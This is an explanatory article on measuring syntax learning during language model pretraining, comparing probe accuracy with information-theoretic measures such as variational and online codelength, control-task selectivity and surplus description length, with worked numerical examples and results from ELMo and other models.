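# Codelength, usable information and probe complexity as measures of syntax learning during language model pretraining

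## Why probe accuracy can stop rising while a model is still learning

Codelength, usable information and probe complexity measure how hard it is to read a linguistic label, such as a part of speech, from a language model's internal states. Researchers turned to them because the usual measure, the accuracy of a small classifier called a probe, often gives nearly the same score to models that differ greatly. This matters most to people studying when a model acquires syntax during training, because probe accuracy on syntactic labels tends to level off early. Either the model has finished learning syntax by then, or it is still learning in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

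### Representations, checkpoints and probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from their context. GPT-type models predict the next word, while BERT-type models predict hidden words in the middle of a sentence. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token using information from the words around it. These new vectors are the model's representations. The word "live" has the same entry in the lookup table whether it is a verb or an adjective, but after a few layers its vectors in "cats live here" and "a live broadcast" can be quite different.

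Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on plain text without linguistic labels. The model starts with random weights. At each step it makes predictions for a batch of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) examined BERT-type models trained for two million steps, with 256 pairs of sentences per step. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) saved about 62 checkpoints while pretraining RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, for a million steps. They saved one every 20,000 steps, and more at the very start, when changes are fastest.

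A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a linguistic label from a model's representations, without changing the model's weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, uses f_l(x) for the representation of input x at layer l and g for the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a label z. Researchers run annotated sentences through the model, train g on some of the resulting vectors and test it on vectors from held-out sentences. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and converts the results into a probability for each label. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds one or more hidden layers and can learn more complicated rules.

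*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) includes the sentence "These cats live in that house", whose part-of-speech tags are determiner, plural noun, present-tense verb, preposition, determiner, singular noun. A part-of-speech probe receives the vector for "cats" and should predict "plural noun". A dependency relation links two words, so a dependency probe receives the vectors for both "cats" and "live" and should predict "nominal subject", because "cats" is the subject of "live". In another version of the task, the probe has to find the word that "cats" depends on, which is "live".

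### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

A probe assigns a probability to every label, but accuracy depends only on which label is most probable. Information-theoretic measures can score all the probabilities, in bits.

Entropy, H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)), is the average uncertainty about an outcome, and also the smallest average number of bits that can record it. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) illustrates it with coloured marbles, but the same formula applies to tags. Four equally likely tags have an entropy of 2 bits, while four tags with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, because a code can use fewer bits for the more common tags.

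Cross-entropy, −Σ q(y) log₂ p(y), is the average number of bits needed per label when the code is based on predicted probabilities p but the labels follow a distribution q. Recording those uneven tags with a code designed for four equally likely tags takes 2 bits per tag instead of 1.75. The average of −log₂ p(correct label) over the test words estimates a probe's cross-entropy. A correct label takes 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of one half, and 2 bits if the probe gave it a quarter.

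The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. If four tags are equally likely and the representation always narrows them to two equally likely candidates, uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

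A probe's cross-entropy cannot, on average, fall below H(Y|X), so the label entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the vectors and the labels. This is why Belinkov can describe training a probe as estimating mutual information. But mutual information doesn't measure how hard the labels are to predict from the vectors. Any reversible scrambling of the vectors leaves it unchanged, even if the scrambling makes the labels much harder for a probe to predict.

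### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and probes get close to that limit quickly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports results from probing OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, at every thousandth step of its early training. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman"). Mean accuracy across the layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there until the series ended at step 36,000. This task depends on single words rather than syntax, but part-of-speech probes face the same limit, since a probe with 97% accuracy can improve by at most three percentage points.

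A barely correct answer also adds as much to accuracy as a confident one. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.4 and the three alternatives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that at a late checkpoint it gives the correct tag 0.99. Over a thousand such words, accuracy is 100% at both checkpoints, but the codelength of the labels falls from about 1,320 bits to about 15. Plain cross-entropy on unseen text would show this change too, so part of what accuracy misses can be measured without a more elaborate method.

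Cross-entropy does not solve the remaining problem, which is that the probe itself learns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that if the original words can still be recovered from a representation, a flexible enough probe will learn any task given enough labelled examples. The Penn Treebank, the standard collection of hand-tagged English sentences, gives a probe about 950,000 labelled words to train on. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned from the treebank and be weak evidence of what the model had learned, and two baselines showed that this problem is serious.

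### Untrained models as a baseline

A probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing, so its accuracy doesn't only reflect learning. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports results for MLP probes trained on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. It compares an LSTM with random weights to LSTMs trained on language modelling, translation and other tasks. The untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on part of speech, and within 8 on supertags, a set of more than 1,300 fine-grained labels that nearly determine a word's place in the parse.

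Zhang and Bowman attributed the untrained network's probe accuracy to memorisation. Random weights still mix neighbouring words into each vector consistently, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which tags went with particular configurations of words. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a vector, and probes on the untrained network were more accurate than those on any trained one. They also cut the probe's training data to 1%. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only 2 points for the best trained model, while the untrained one fell below all the trained models and even below the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. Syntax was therefore easier to learn from the trained representations, but the difference was barely visible with the full dataset.

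Any series of checkpoints provides the same baseline, since step 0 is an untrained model. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes on BERT-type models at step 0 already scored above 0.60 on part of speech. They measured macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages over label classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Probe scores over pretraining therefore start well above zero and soon reach their ceiling, so anything the model learns about the label can raise the score only within the narrow range between.

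### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang built a control task by keeping the trained model and randomising the labels. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, at roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "House" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help with this task, because the probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember the arbitrary tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and a low value means that the probe could have reached much of its score on the real task by memorising.

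The table gives their results for ELMo, an LSTM-based language model, at its first contextual layer. All figures are percentages or differences between them.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes have similar accuracy, but the MLPs learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones, and even the linear probe memorised a good deal. When predicting which word another word depends on, the MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer of the part-of-speech MLP from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for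 tagging.

Selectivity also distinguished trained from untrained representations when accuracy did not. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version of ELMo with random weights in the layers above the word embeddings, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained version rely on word identity, which is still easy to read there, while probes on the trained second layer have to rely on something closer to part of speech.

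There are two objections to using control tasks, and the more serious one concerns comparisons over time. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve a control task, because each word has only one label. Real tagging is a different sort of problem, since a word like "live" can be a verb or an adjective. A probe can therefore score higher on the control task than on the real one. In Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), a large MLP trained on ELMo's context-free word embeddings scored 96.3% on the control task's random tags and 93.7% on the real tags.

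The other objection is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the probed model has random weights. It also varied between layers in Hewitt and Liang's results, where a linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and about 65% on its second. Selectivity could therefore rise during pretraining because part of speech has become easier to read, or only because word identity has become harder to read, and the score alone doesn't show which.

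With both baselines, researchers saw clear differences in accuracy only after they gave the probe less data or a smaller architecture. Voita and Titov treated these restrictions as indirect ways of measuring the effort it takes to get from the representation to the label, and proposed measuring that effort directly.

### Flat scores over pretraining

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, tracked ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, over a million training steps. Probe scores for parts of speech and phrase types rose during the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa made 97% of its improvement on their linguistic probes within the first 20% of training. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) also reports that syntactic probes peaked early, while semantic probes kept improving.

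Saphra and Lopez had already given some reason to distrust such plateaus. They trained an LSTM language model for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and probed it after each one. Tagging accuracy stayed fairly stable throughout, although the model's predictions improved and its representations changed substantially. They concluded that probes of this kind are ineffective for studying how a model learns. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar pattern in OLMo-1B, using a test of whether the model itself assigns higher probability to correct subject–verb agreement than to incorrect agreement. Accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens of training text, while the activations in the middle layers kept changing up to three trillion.

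Changing activations are weak evidence about syntax, though. Activations also encode topic, facts about the world and anything else that helps predict a word, and any of these could be causing the change. To show that syntax in particular is still developing, a measure has to depend on the syntactic labels, as accuracy does, and be able to keep changing after accuracy plateaus.

When probe accuracy stops rising, the effort needed to extract syntactic information from the model may still be falling. This effort can be measured as the number of bits needed to convey the labels, the number of examples a probe needs, or the size of the probe. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose codelength for their checkpoints on the grounds that accuracy fails to capture this effort. If effort keeps falling after accuracy has levelled off, the accuracy plateau dates the end of syntax learning too early. If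 both level off together, the plateau may be real, and measuring effort adds little to the dating.

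## Codelength: counting the bits needed to send the labels

Codelength measures the effort needed to read labels from representations by counting the bits needed to send the labels. In Voita and Titov's description, Alice and Bob both have the representations x₁, …, xₙ of the words in a dataset. Alice also has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, each from one of K classes, and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The length of the message depends on how well the labels can be predicted from the representations, and on how much Alice has to tell Bob before he can make those predictions. Researchers calculate this length under an ideal code without actually sending a message.

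The game applies Jorma Rissanen's 1978 minimum description length principle, a general method for choosing between explanations. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with 10,000-bit strings. A one-line program can print a string that repeats 0001, but the shortest program for a string of coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the string itself. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so the best explanation minimises the bits for the explanation plus the bits for the data given the explanation. In probing, the explanation is the probe and the data are the labels.

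### Data cost, the uniform code and compression

Suppose first that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe, which gives the correct label of word i a probability p(yᵢ|xᵢ). An ideal code spends −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits on that label, so the whole set takes

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits,

plus at most one bit for rounding. This is the data cost. It is the same cross-entropy that an ordinary probe minimises in training, summed over the labels instead of averaged. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on 1,600 labels has a data cost of 320 bits.

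For comparison, Alice could ignore the representations and treat all K classes as equally likely. This uniform code takes log₂ K bits per label, or n log₂ K in total. With four classes, 1,600 labels take 3,200 bits. The roughly 950,000 part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank training data, with 45 classes, take a little over 5 million bits. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength achieved, so a compression of 1 means no saving and higher values are better. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) reports the inverse, for which lower is better. For a series of checkpoints, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues instead use the codelength ratio, which is each later codelength divided by the codelength at step 0.

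A compression slightly above 1 is not evidence that the representations helped. The four tags with uneven frequencies in the entropy example average 1.75 bits each, so Alice can send 1,600 labels in about 2,800 bits without using the representations, which is a compression of 1.14.

No code can average fewer than H(Y|X) bits per label, so using the representations saves at most the mutual information, I(X;Y), per label compared with a code based on label frequencies alone. If the representation always narrows four equally likely tags to two equally likely ones, 1,600 labels need at least 1,600 bits on average, and compression cannot reliably exceed 2. If the representation determines the label completely, H(Y|X) is zero and no longer limits compression, which can keep rising when accuracy is already close to 100%.

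The bound applies to the total codelength, including the bits Alice uses to convey the probe. High mutual information is necessary for a short code but doesn't guarantee one, because the rule connecting representations to labels may take many bits to describe. Bob starts with no labels, so he can't train the probe in advance. Alice can either send him the probe's weights, as in the variational code, or send the labels in sequence so that he can train the probe on those he has already received, as in the online code.

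### The variational code

Sending a probe by writing out its weights at the standard 32 bits each takes far too many bits. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, reading vectors of 1,024 numbers and choosing among 45 tags, has about 2 million weights. Sending them this way would take some 66 million bits, over ten times as many as the uniform code needs for every tag in the Penn Treebank training data. Blier and Ollivier make the same point about image classifiers, where sending a network with a million weights takes about 200 times as many bits as sending the labels with the uniform code.

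Most of those bits are wasted, because few weights need such precision. If the predictions barely change when a weight moves from 0.3 to 0.5, Alice can save bits by specifying it roughly. The variational code formalises this with two probability distributions over the weights, α and β.

The first, α, is the prior. Alice and Bob agree on it before she sees any labels, and it gives high probability to simple probes, for example those with most weights near zero. The second, β, is the result of training, so the training procedure finds a range of acceptable values for each weight instead of a single number. The codelength is

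L_var = KL(β‖α) + E_β[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where θ stands for the probe's weights and E_β is an average over weights drawn from β. The second term is the data cost. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model cost. It is the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) over weights drawn from β. It is zero if β is identical to α, and rises as β becomes narrower than the prior or moves away from it.

It may seem odd that a range of values should be cheaper to send than a single value. The explanation is an argument called "bits back", which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to a coding scheme that Wallace published in 1990. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied it to neural networks in 1993 and gave it its name. It has four steps:

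1. Alice trains the probe and obtains β. She draws one exact set of weights from β, using a string of random bits to make the choice.
2. She sends these exact weights with a code based on α. This is expensive, because she specifies every weight to many decimal places.
3. She sends the labels with a code based on the probe that has these weights.
4. Bob now has both representations and labels, so he can run the same training algorithm and obtain β himself. From β and the weights he received, he works out which random bits Alice used.

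Alice could have used those random bits to carry another message, so they don't count towards the codelength of the labels. She uses −log₂ α(θ) bits to send a given set of weights θ and recovers −log₂ β(θ) bits, and the average difference is KL(β‖α). Extra decimal places add the same number of bits to both amounts, so they don't change the difference.

Suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight's β is the same distribution, sending it takes no bits. If β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, it takes about 1.2 bits. With the same mean, it takes 3.3 bits at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 6.6 at 0.01. Each further tenfold reduction in standard deviation adds about 3.3 bits, so the extra precision shortens the total codelength only if it saves more than that on the labels.

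Training minimises the total number of bits needed to send the weights and the labels, so a probe becomes more complicated only where this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights. Blier and Ollivier demonstrated this with a small network for classifying handwritten digits. With the true labels, the total fell well below the uniform codelength, and the weights accounted for about half of the total. With random labels, the total approached the uniform codelength and the number of bits for the weights fell to zero, because memorising the labels would have added at least as many bits as it saved. No code is likely to shorten random labels by much, since the chance that a given code shortens a uniformly random sequence of labels by more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand.

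The best β is the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution that follows from combining the prior with the labels. It is usually too hard to compute, so researchers restrict β to simpler distributions, such as those that treat the weights as independent. Honkela and Valpola show that this lengthens the code by the divergence between the chosen β and the exact posterior. A variational codelength is therefore an upper bound on the codelength that the exact posterior would give with the same prior and type of probe.

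Voita and Titov took their prior from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, where Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) designed it to make networks smaller. Each weight has a normal distribution centred on zero, with a width that is itself uncertain. This favours weights very close to zero but allows a few large ones. Weights attached to the same neuron share a width, so training can remove whole neurons. Louizos and colleagues delete a neuron when the uncertainty about its shared width is large enough relative to the width's average.

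The method therefore produces a pruned probe along with the codelength, and researchers can inspect the probe's size. In Voita and Titov's ELMo experiments, hidden layers that started with 1,000 neurons ended with 33 to 75 for real part-of-speech tags. Training determines the probe's size in this method, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes to find a suitable one.

### The online code

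Grünwald reports that in 1984 Rissanen avoided the problem of coding the model by using a one-part code instead of a two-part one. The online code is a one-part code. It is also called the prequential code, from "predictive sequential", after an approach to statistics that A. P. Dawid proposed the same year. Alice sends the labels in blocks, and Bob trains the probe on the blocks he has already received, so she never has to send any weights.

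Before they start, Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training algorithm and the random seed, so that both will get exactly the same probe from the same data. They also divide the dataset into S blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code, because there is nothing to train on yet. Both then train a probe θ₁ on the first t₁ labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the second block. Once Bob has decoded that block, both train a new probe θ₂ on all t₂ labels, and Alice uses it for the third. They continue until Bob has every label. The codelength is

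L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p_θᵢ(yⱼ|xⱼ),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the labels in block i + 1, from position tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. In other words, each block after the first costs its number of labels times the average loss of a probe trained only on the earlier blocks.

Every label after the first block is new to the probe that encodes it, so a probe can't shorten the code by memorising labels unless this also helps it to predict later ones. A representation gets a short code if a probe can learn to predict the labels from few examples. Zhang and Bowman tested for the same property by cutting the probe's training data to 1%, but they had to choose the amount, while the online code combines results from many amounts. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks. The first held 0.1% of the dataset, and each later one roughly doubled the number of labels sent so far.

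This sum can be pictured as an area on a plot of the probe's loss on new examples against the number of examples it trained on. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that if Alice and Bob retrain after every label, the expected online codelength is the area under this curve from zero to n. With blocks, the curve becomes a staircase, where each step is as wide as its block and as high as the loss on it. Since the loss normally falls as the data grow, the staircase lies slightly above the curve, and smaller blocks give a shorter code but require more training runs. The area also depends on n, so codelengths from datasets of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

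### Two checkpoints compared

Two checkpoints can have the same final performance but different codelengths. Suppose a dataset has 1,600 labels in four classes, divided into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. A researcher computes the online code for checkpoint A and for a later checkpoint, B.

| Labels | Number in block | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
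|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 2.0 (uniform) | 200 | 2.0 (uniform) | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.4 | 160 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 0.2 | 160 |
| All | 1,600 | | 800 | | 560 |

The uniform code takes 3,200 bits, so compression is 4.0 at A and about 5.7 at B. If A were the step-0 model, B's codelength ratio would be 70%.

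An ordinary probe would show almost none of this difference, because the two probes have the same loss on the last block, after training on 800 labels. The whole 240-bit gap comes from labels 101 to 800, where B's probe had the lower loss because it learned faster. It reached a loss of 0.2 after training on 400 labels, while A's needed 800.

To separate the data cost from the model cost, the researcher trains one more probe on all 1,600 labels and measures its loss on those same labels. Suppose this is 0.2 bits per label at both checkpoints. Someone who already had the final probe could then receive the labels for 1,600 × 0.2 = 320 bits. This is the data cost. Bob doesn't have the final probe at the start, and Voita and Titov, following Blier and Ollivier, interpret the extra bits he needs as the cost of the model:

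model cost = online codelength − data cost.

This gives 800 − 320 = 480 bits for A and 560 − 320 = 240 bits for B. The final probes fit the labels equally well, but B's takes half as many bits. These bits are the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the length of the final model in the same way. The five blocks contribute 180, 100, 120, 80 and 0 bits to this area for A, and 180, 40, 20, 0 and 0 bits for B.

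The first block always uses the uniform code, so its 180 bits are the same for both checkpoints and depend on the block size, not the representations. Without them, the codelengths would be 300 and 60 bits, a ratio of five to one instead of two to one. Voita and Titov's first block is only 0.1% of the data, which makes this fixed contribution very small.

Separating the data part of the codelength from the model part matters for working out when a model learns syntax, because the total can fall for two reasons and doesn't show which one applies. If the final loss falls, the data part falls with it, and the cross-entropy of an ordinary probe would have shown the same improvement. If the final loss stays the same and the model part falls, as it does here, the labels have become easier to learn in a way that neither accuracy nor final cross-entropy measures.

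### Interpreting the online model cost

The model cost is a separate term in the variational code's formula, but in the online code it is only a difference between two codelengths. Every bit that Alice sends in the online code encodes a label. Bob still ends up with the trained probe, so the message must contain information about it, but Blier and Ollivier offered this as an interpretation and did not prove it.

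Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* Training the same network many times on the same inputs, each time with labels drawn afresh from the process that produces them, gives a distribution over final weights. Yang and colleagues show that, when training is deterministic, the expected difference between the online codelength and the final training loss is at least the average number of bits needed to identify the trained weights under this distribution. The difference is therefore an upper limit on the size of the model in this sense, and may be well above it.

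The proof requires that the final network fits its training labels well and that its weights don't almost completely identify those labels. The difference is not meaningful when the network fits badly. Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Three had a negative model cost, and all three had a training accuracy below 25%. The networks were image classifiers, but a weak probe on a hard syntactic task could have the same problem, especially at an early checkpoint. Model costs are easiest to trust where the final probe performs well, which is also where accuracy has levelled off.

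The model cost also depends on which final loss is subtracted. Voita and Titov subtract the final probe's loss on its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract its loss on new examples. The two versions differ most when a probe memorises. Suppose the 1,600 labels in the example were random. No probe could predict the next block, so the online codelength would be about 3,200 bits at best. A large enough probe could still memorise all the labels and bring its training loss close to zero, so Voita and Titov's version would give a model cost of about 3,200 bits. The probe's loss on new examples would be about 2 bits per label at best, so the other version would give a model cost near zero.

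Both answers are reasonable. The first counts everything the probe had to learn, and the second counts only what helps it predict new labels. For a study of syntax learning, the first is closer to the effort Voita and Titov wanted to measure, but a researcher who uses it should check that the probe's loss on new examples is similar in the cases being compared. Otherwise the researcher could mistake a change in memorisation for a change in how easy the syntax is to read.

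### Choosing a code for many checkpoints

The online code is easier to set up because it uses an ordinary probe and training procedure, repeated on larger and larger portions of the data. The variational code needs a different loss function, a choice of prior, and special layers that store a distribution for each weight. It can also need longer training. Voita and Titov trained their variational probes for 200 epochs to give the pruning time to work.

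Measuring many checkpoints with the online code takes many training runs. With Voita and Titov's blocks, each model and task needs ten probes, plus an eleventh to separate the two parts of the codelength. The first ten training sets together contain only about as many examples as the full dataset, so if each probe trains for the same number of epochs, the ten take about as much computing as one ordinary probe. There are still more runs to manage, and any two checkpoints being compared should have the same blocks, order of examples and random seed, since all of these can affect the result.

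Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose the variational code. With 290 models and nine tasks, they needed 2,610 training runs, whereas the online code with Voita and Titov's blocks would have required 26,100. They also wanted to compare the directions that probes use at different checkpoints, which is easier with one probe per checkpoint and task than with ten. To keep the work manageable, they limited each run to 30 epochs, compared with Voita and Titov's 200. If some of their probes had not finished shrinking by then, the reported codelengths would be somewhat too long.

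The two codes gave similar results in Voita and Titov's ELMo experiments, but on the image dataset CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best online codelength was about half their best variational one. For a new series of checkpoints, the online code is the better default if the aim is only to see when codelength stops falling, because it requires no prior and works with any probe. The variational code is worth the extra work for studying the probe's size or the directions it uses.

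## How far codelength can be trusted

The main evidence for preferring codelength to accuracy comes from Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo. They compared the two measures in cases where one answer seemed clearly right, then checked whether the results survived changes to the probe and the random seed. Codelength did well, with one exception. Later work raised objections about dataset size, the choice of prior and the test data. The scale of the representations could also make codelength fall during pretraining when nothing about syntax has changed.

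### Real tags and random tags

The first test repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Accuracies are percentages and codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random tags | Variational code: real / random | Online code: real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
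| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Probes on layer 0, which holds the context-free word embeddings, were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 64% more bits with the variational code and 75% more with the online code. The random tags took more bits because they needed larger probes. After pruning, the probes for the real tags had 33 and 49 neurons in their two hidden layers, and those for the random tags had 214 and 137.

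Voita and Titov then varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 neurons. Layer 0 accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones with all but the two smallest of the ten probes. The real tags had the shorter code with all ten, and their variational codelength stayed between 159 and 163 kbits. Codelength for the random tags varied more, from 254 to 336 kbits with the variational code and from 275 to 438 kbits with the online code. So codelength depends little on the probe's size when a small probe is enough, but more when the labels are hard to learn, as syntactic labels may be at an early checkpoint.

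Voita and Titov are a little unfair to call accuracy wrong in those eight settings. Each word has only one random tag, so the random tags really are more predictable than the real ones from context-free embeddings. Accuracy doesn't show that they are also harder to learn. A probe has to learn each word's random tag separately, whereas real tags follow patterns that many words share.

The seed results matter more for checkpoints. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the order. Layer 1 had the shorter codelength with all five seeds, by a clear margin. Nobody knows the true order of these layers, so this is evidence that codelength is consistent, not that it is correct. Still, checkpoints on an accuracy plateau may differ by only a tenth of a point, and a researcher can't detect a trend that small if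 changing the seed moves accuracy by as much.

### Trained and untrained models

For the second test, Voita and Titov compared a trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. They used edge probing, a set of tasks in which the probe receives only the vectors for one or two marked stretches of a sentence. Each table cell gives the trained model's result first.

| Task and layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
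|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, layer 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Part of speech, layer 2 | 97.5 / 95.7 | 252 / 273 | 216 / 294 |
| Dependency labels, layer 1 | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 |
| Dependency labels, layer 2 | 92.8 / 90.4 | 94 / 103 | 82 / 106 |

The trained model has the shorter codelength in every row, but the size of the gap, and so the estimate of how much the model has learned, depends heavily on which code is used. If the random model were a step-0 baseline, the codelength ratio for part of speech on layer 2 would be 92% with the variational code and 73% with the online code.

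It is also unclear whether codelength separates the models better than accuracy does, because accuracy expressed as an error rate separates them at least as sharply. On layer 1, the part-of-speech probe mislabelled nearly twice as many words with the random model (4.3%) as with the trained one (2.2%), although accuracy differed by only 2.1 points. The two codes were only 31% and 53% longer with the random model. For dependency labels on the same layer, the random model produced 62% more errors, and its codes were 29% and 43% longer. Codelength's stability across seeds and probe sizes is a stronger argument for using it.

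The exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On layer 2, the variational code was longer for the trained model (56.8 kbits) than for the random one (54.3 kbits), although the trained model's accuracy was higher. The online code gave the expected order, with 55 kbits for the trained model and 65 for the random one. Coreference isn't a syntactic task, but this result shows that the variational code can rank a random model above a trained one.

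These numbers also can't serve as a step-0 baseline, because the random version of ELMo kept its trained word embeddings, whereas a language model at step 0 has random embeddings too.

### Dataset size and surplus description length

A codelength is a total over n labels, and Whitney and colleagues showed that changing n can change which representation has the shorter code. Suppose that once a probe has settled at its final loss, encoding the labels takes 100 + 0.3n bits with representation A and 400 + 0.1n bits with representation B. The probe learns quickly from A but never gets below 0.3 bits per label, while with B it learns more slowly and reaches 0.1. The codes are equally long when 0.2n = 300, so B has the shorter code once n exceeds 1,500. The compression figures assume four classes, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per label.

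| Labels (n) | A: bits | B: bits | A: compression | B: compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 450 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,500 | 550 | 550 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5,000 | 1,600 | 900 | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| 50,000 | 15,100 | 5,400 | 6.6 | 18.5 |

Researchers often report compression to remove the effect of dataset size. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) gives this reason for using compression to compare BERT with two related models. But dividing by the uniform codelength only cancels growth proportional to n, and it does not move the crossing.

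Whitney and colleagues found a similar crossing in ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task. With 461 labelled examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 0's code was 76% longer than layer 1's. Layer 0's embeddings don't depend on context, so a probe can learn the common words from them quickly but can't resolve ambiguous words, however many examples it sees.

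Their alternative is surplus description length. The researcher first chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved, and then adds up only the loss above it:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here a probe trained on i labels has expected loss L(i) on new examples. On a plot of loss against number of training examples, SDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the tolerance ε. Once the probe's loss reaches ε, further data add nothing to SDL, so it no longer depends on n. For the two checkpoints compared earlier with the online code, a tolerance of 0.2 bits gives SDLs of 480 and 240 bits, the same as their model costs. A simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the number of labels the probe needs to reach the tolerance.

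With representations A and B, a tolerance ε of 0.1 gives B an SDL of 400 bits, while A's grows without limit because its probe never gets that good. With a tolerance of 0.3, A's SDL is 100 bits and B's is somewhere below 400, depending on how fast its loss falls, so A may well have the lower SDL. The order therefore still depends on the choice of ε, but a researcher can defend that choice by saying how good a probe ought to be, whereas n is usually just the amount of text that someone happened to annotate.

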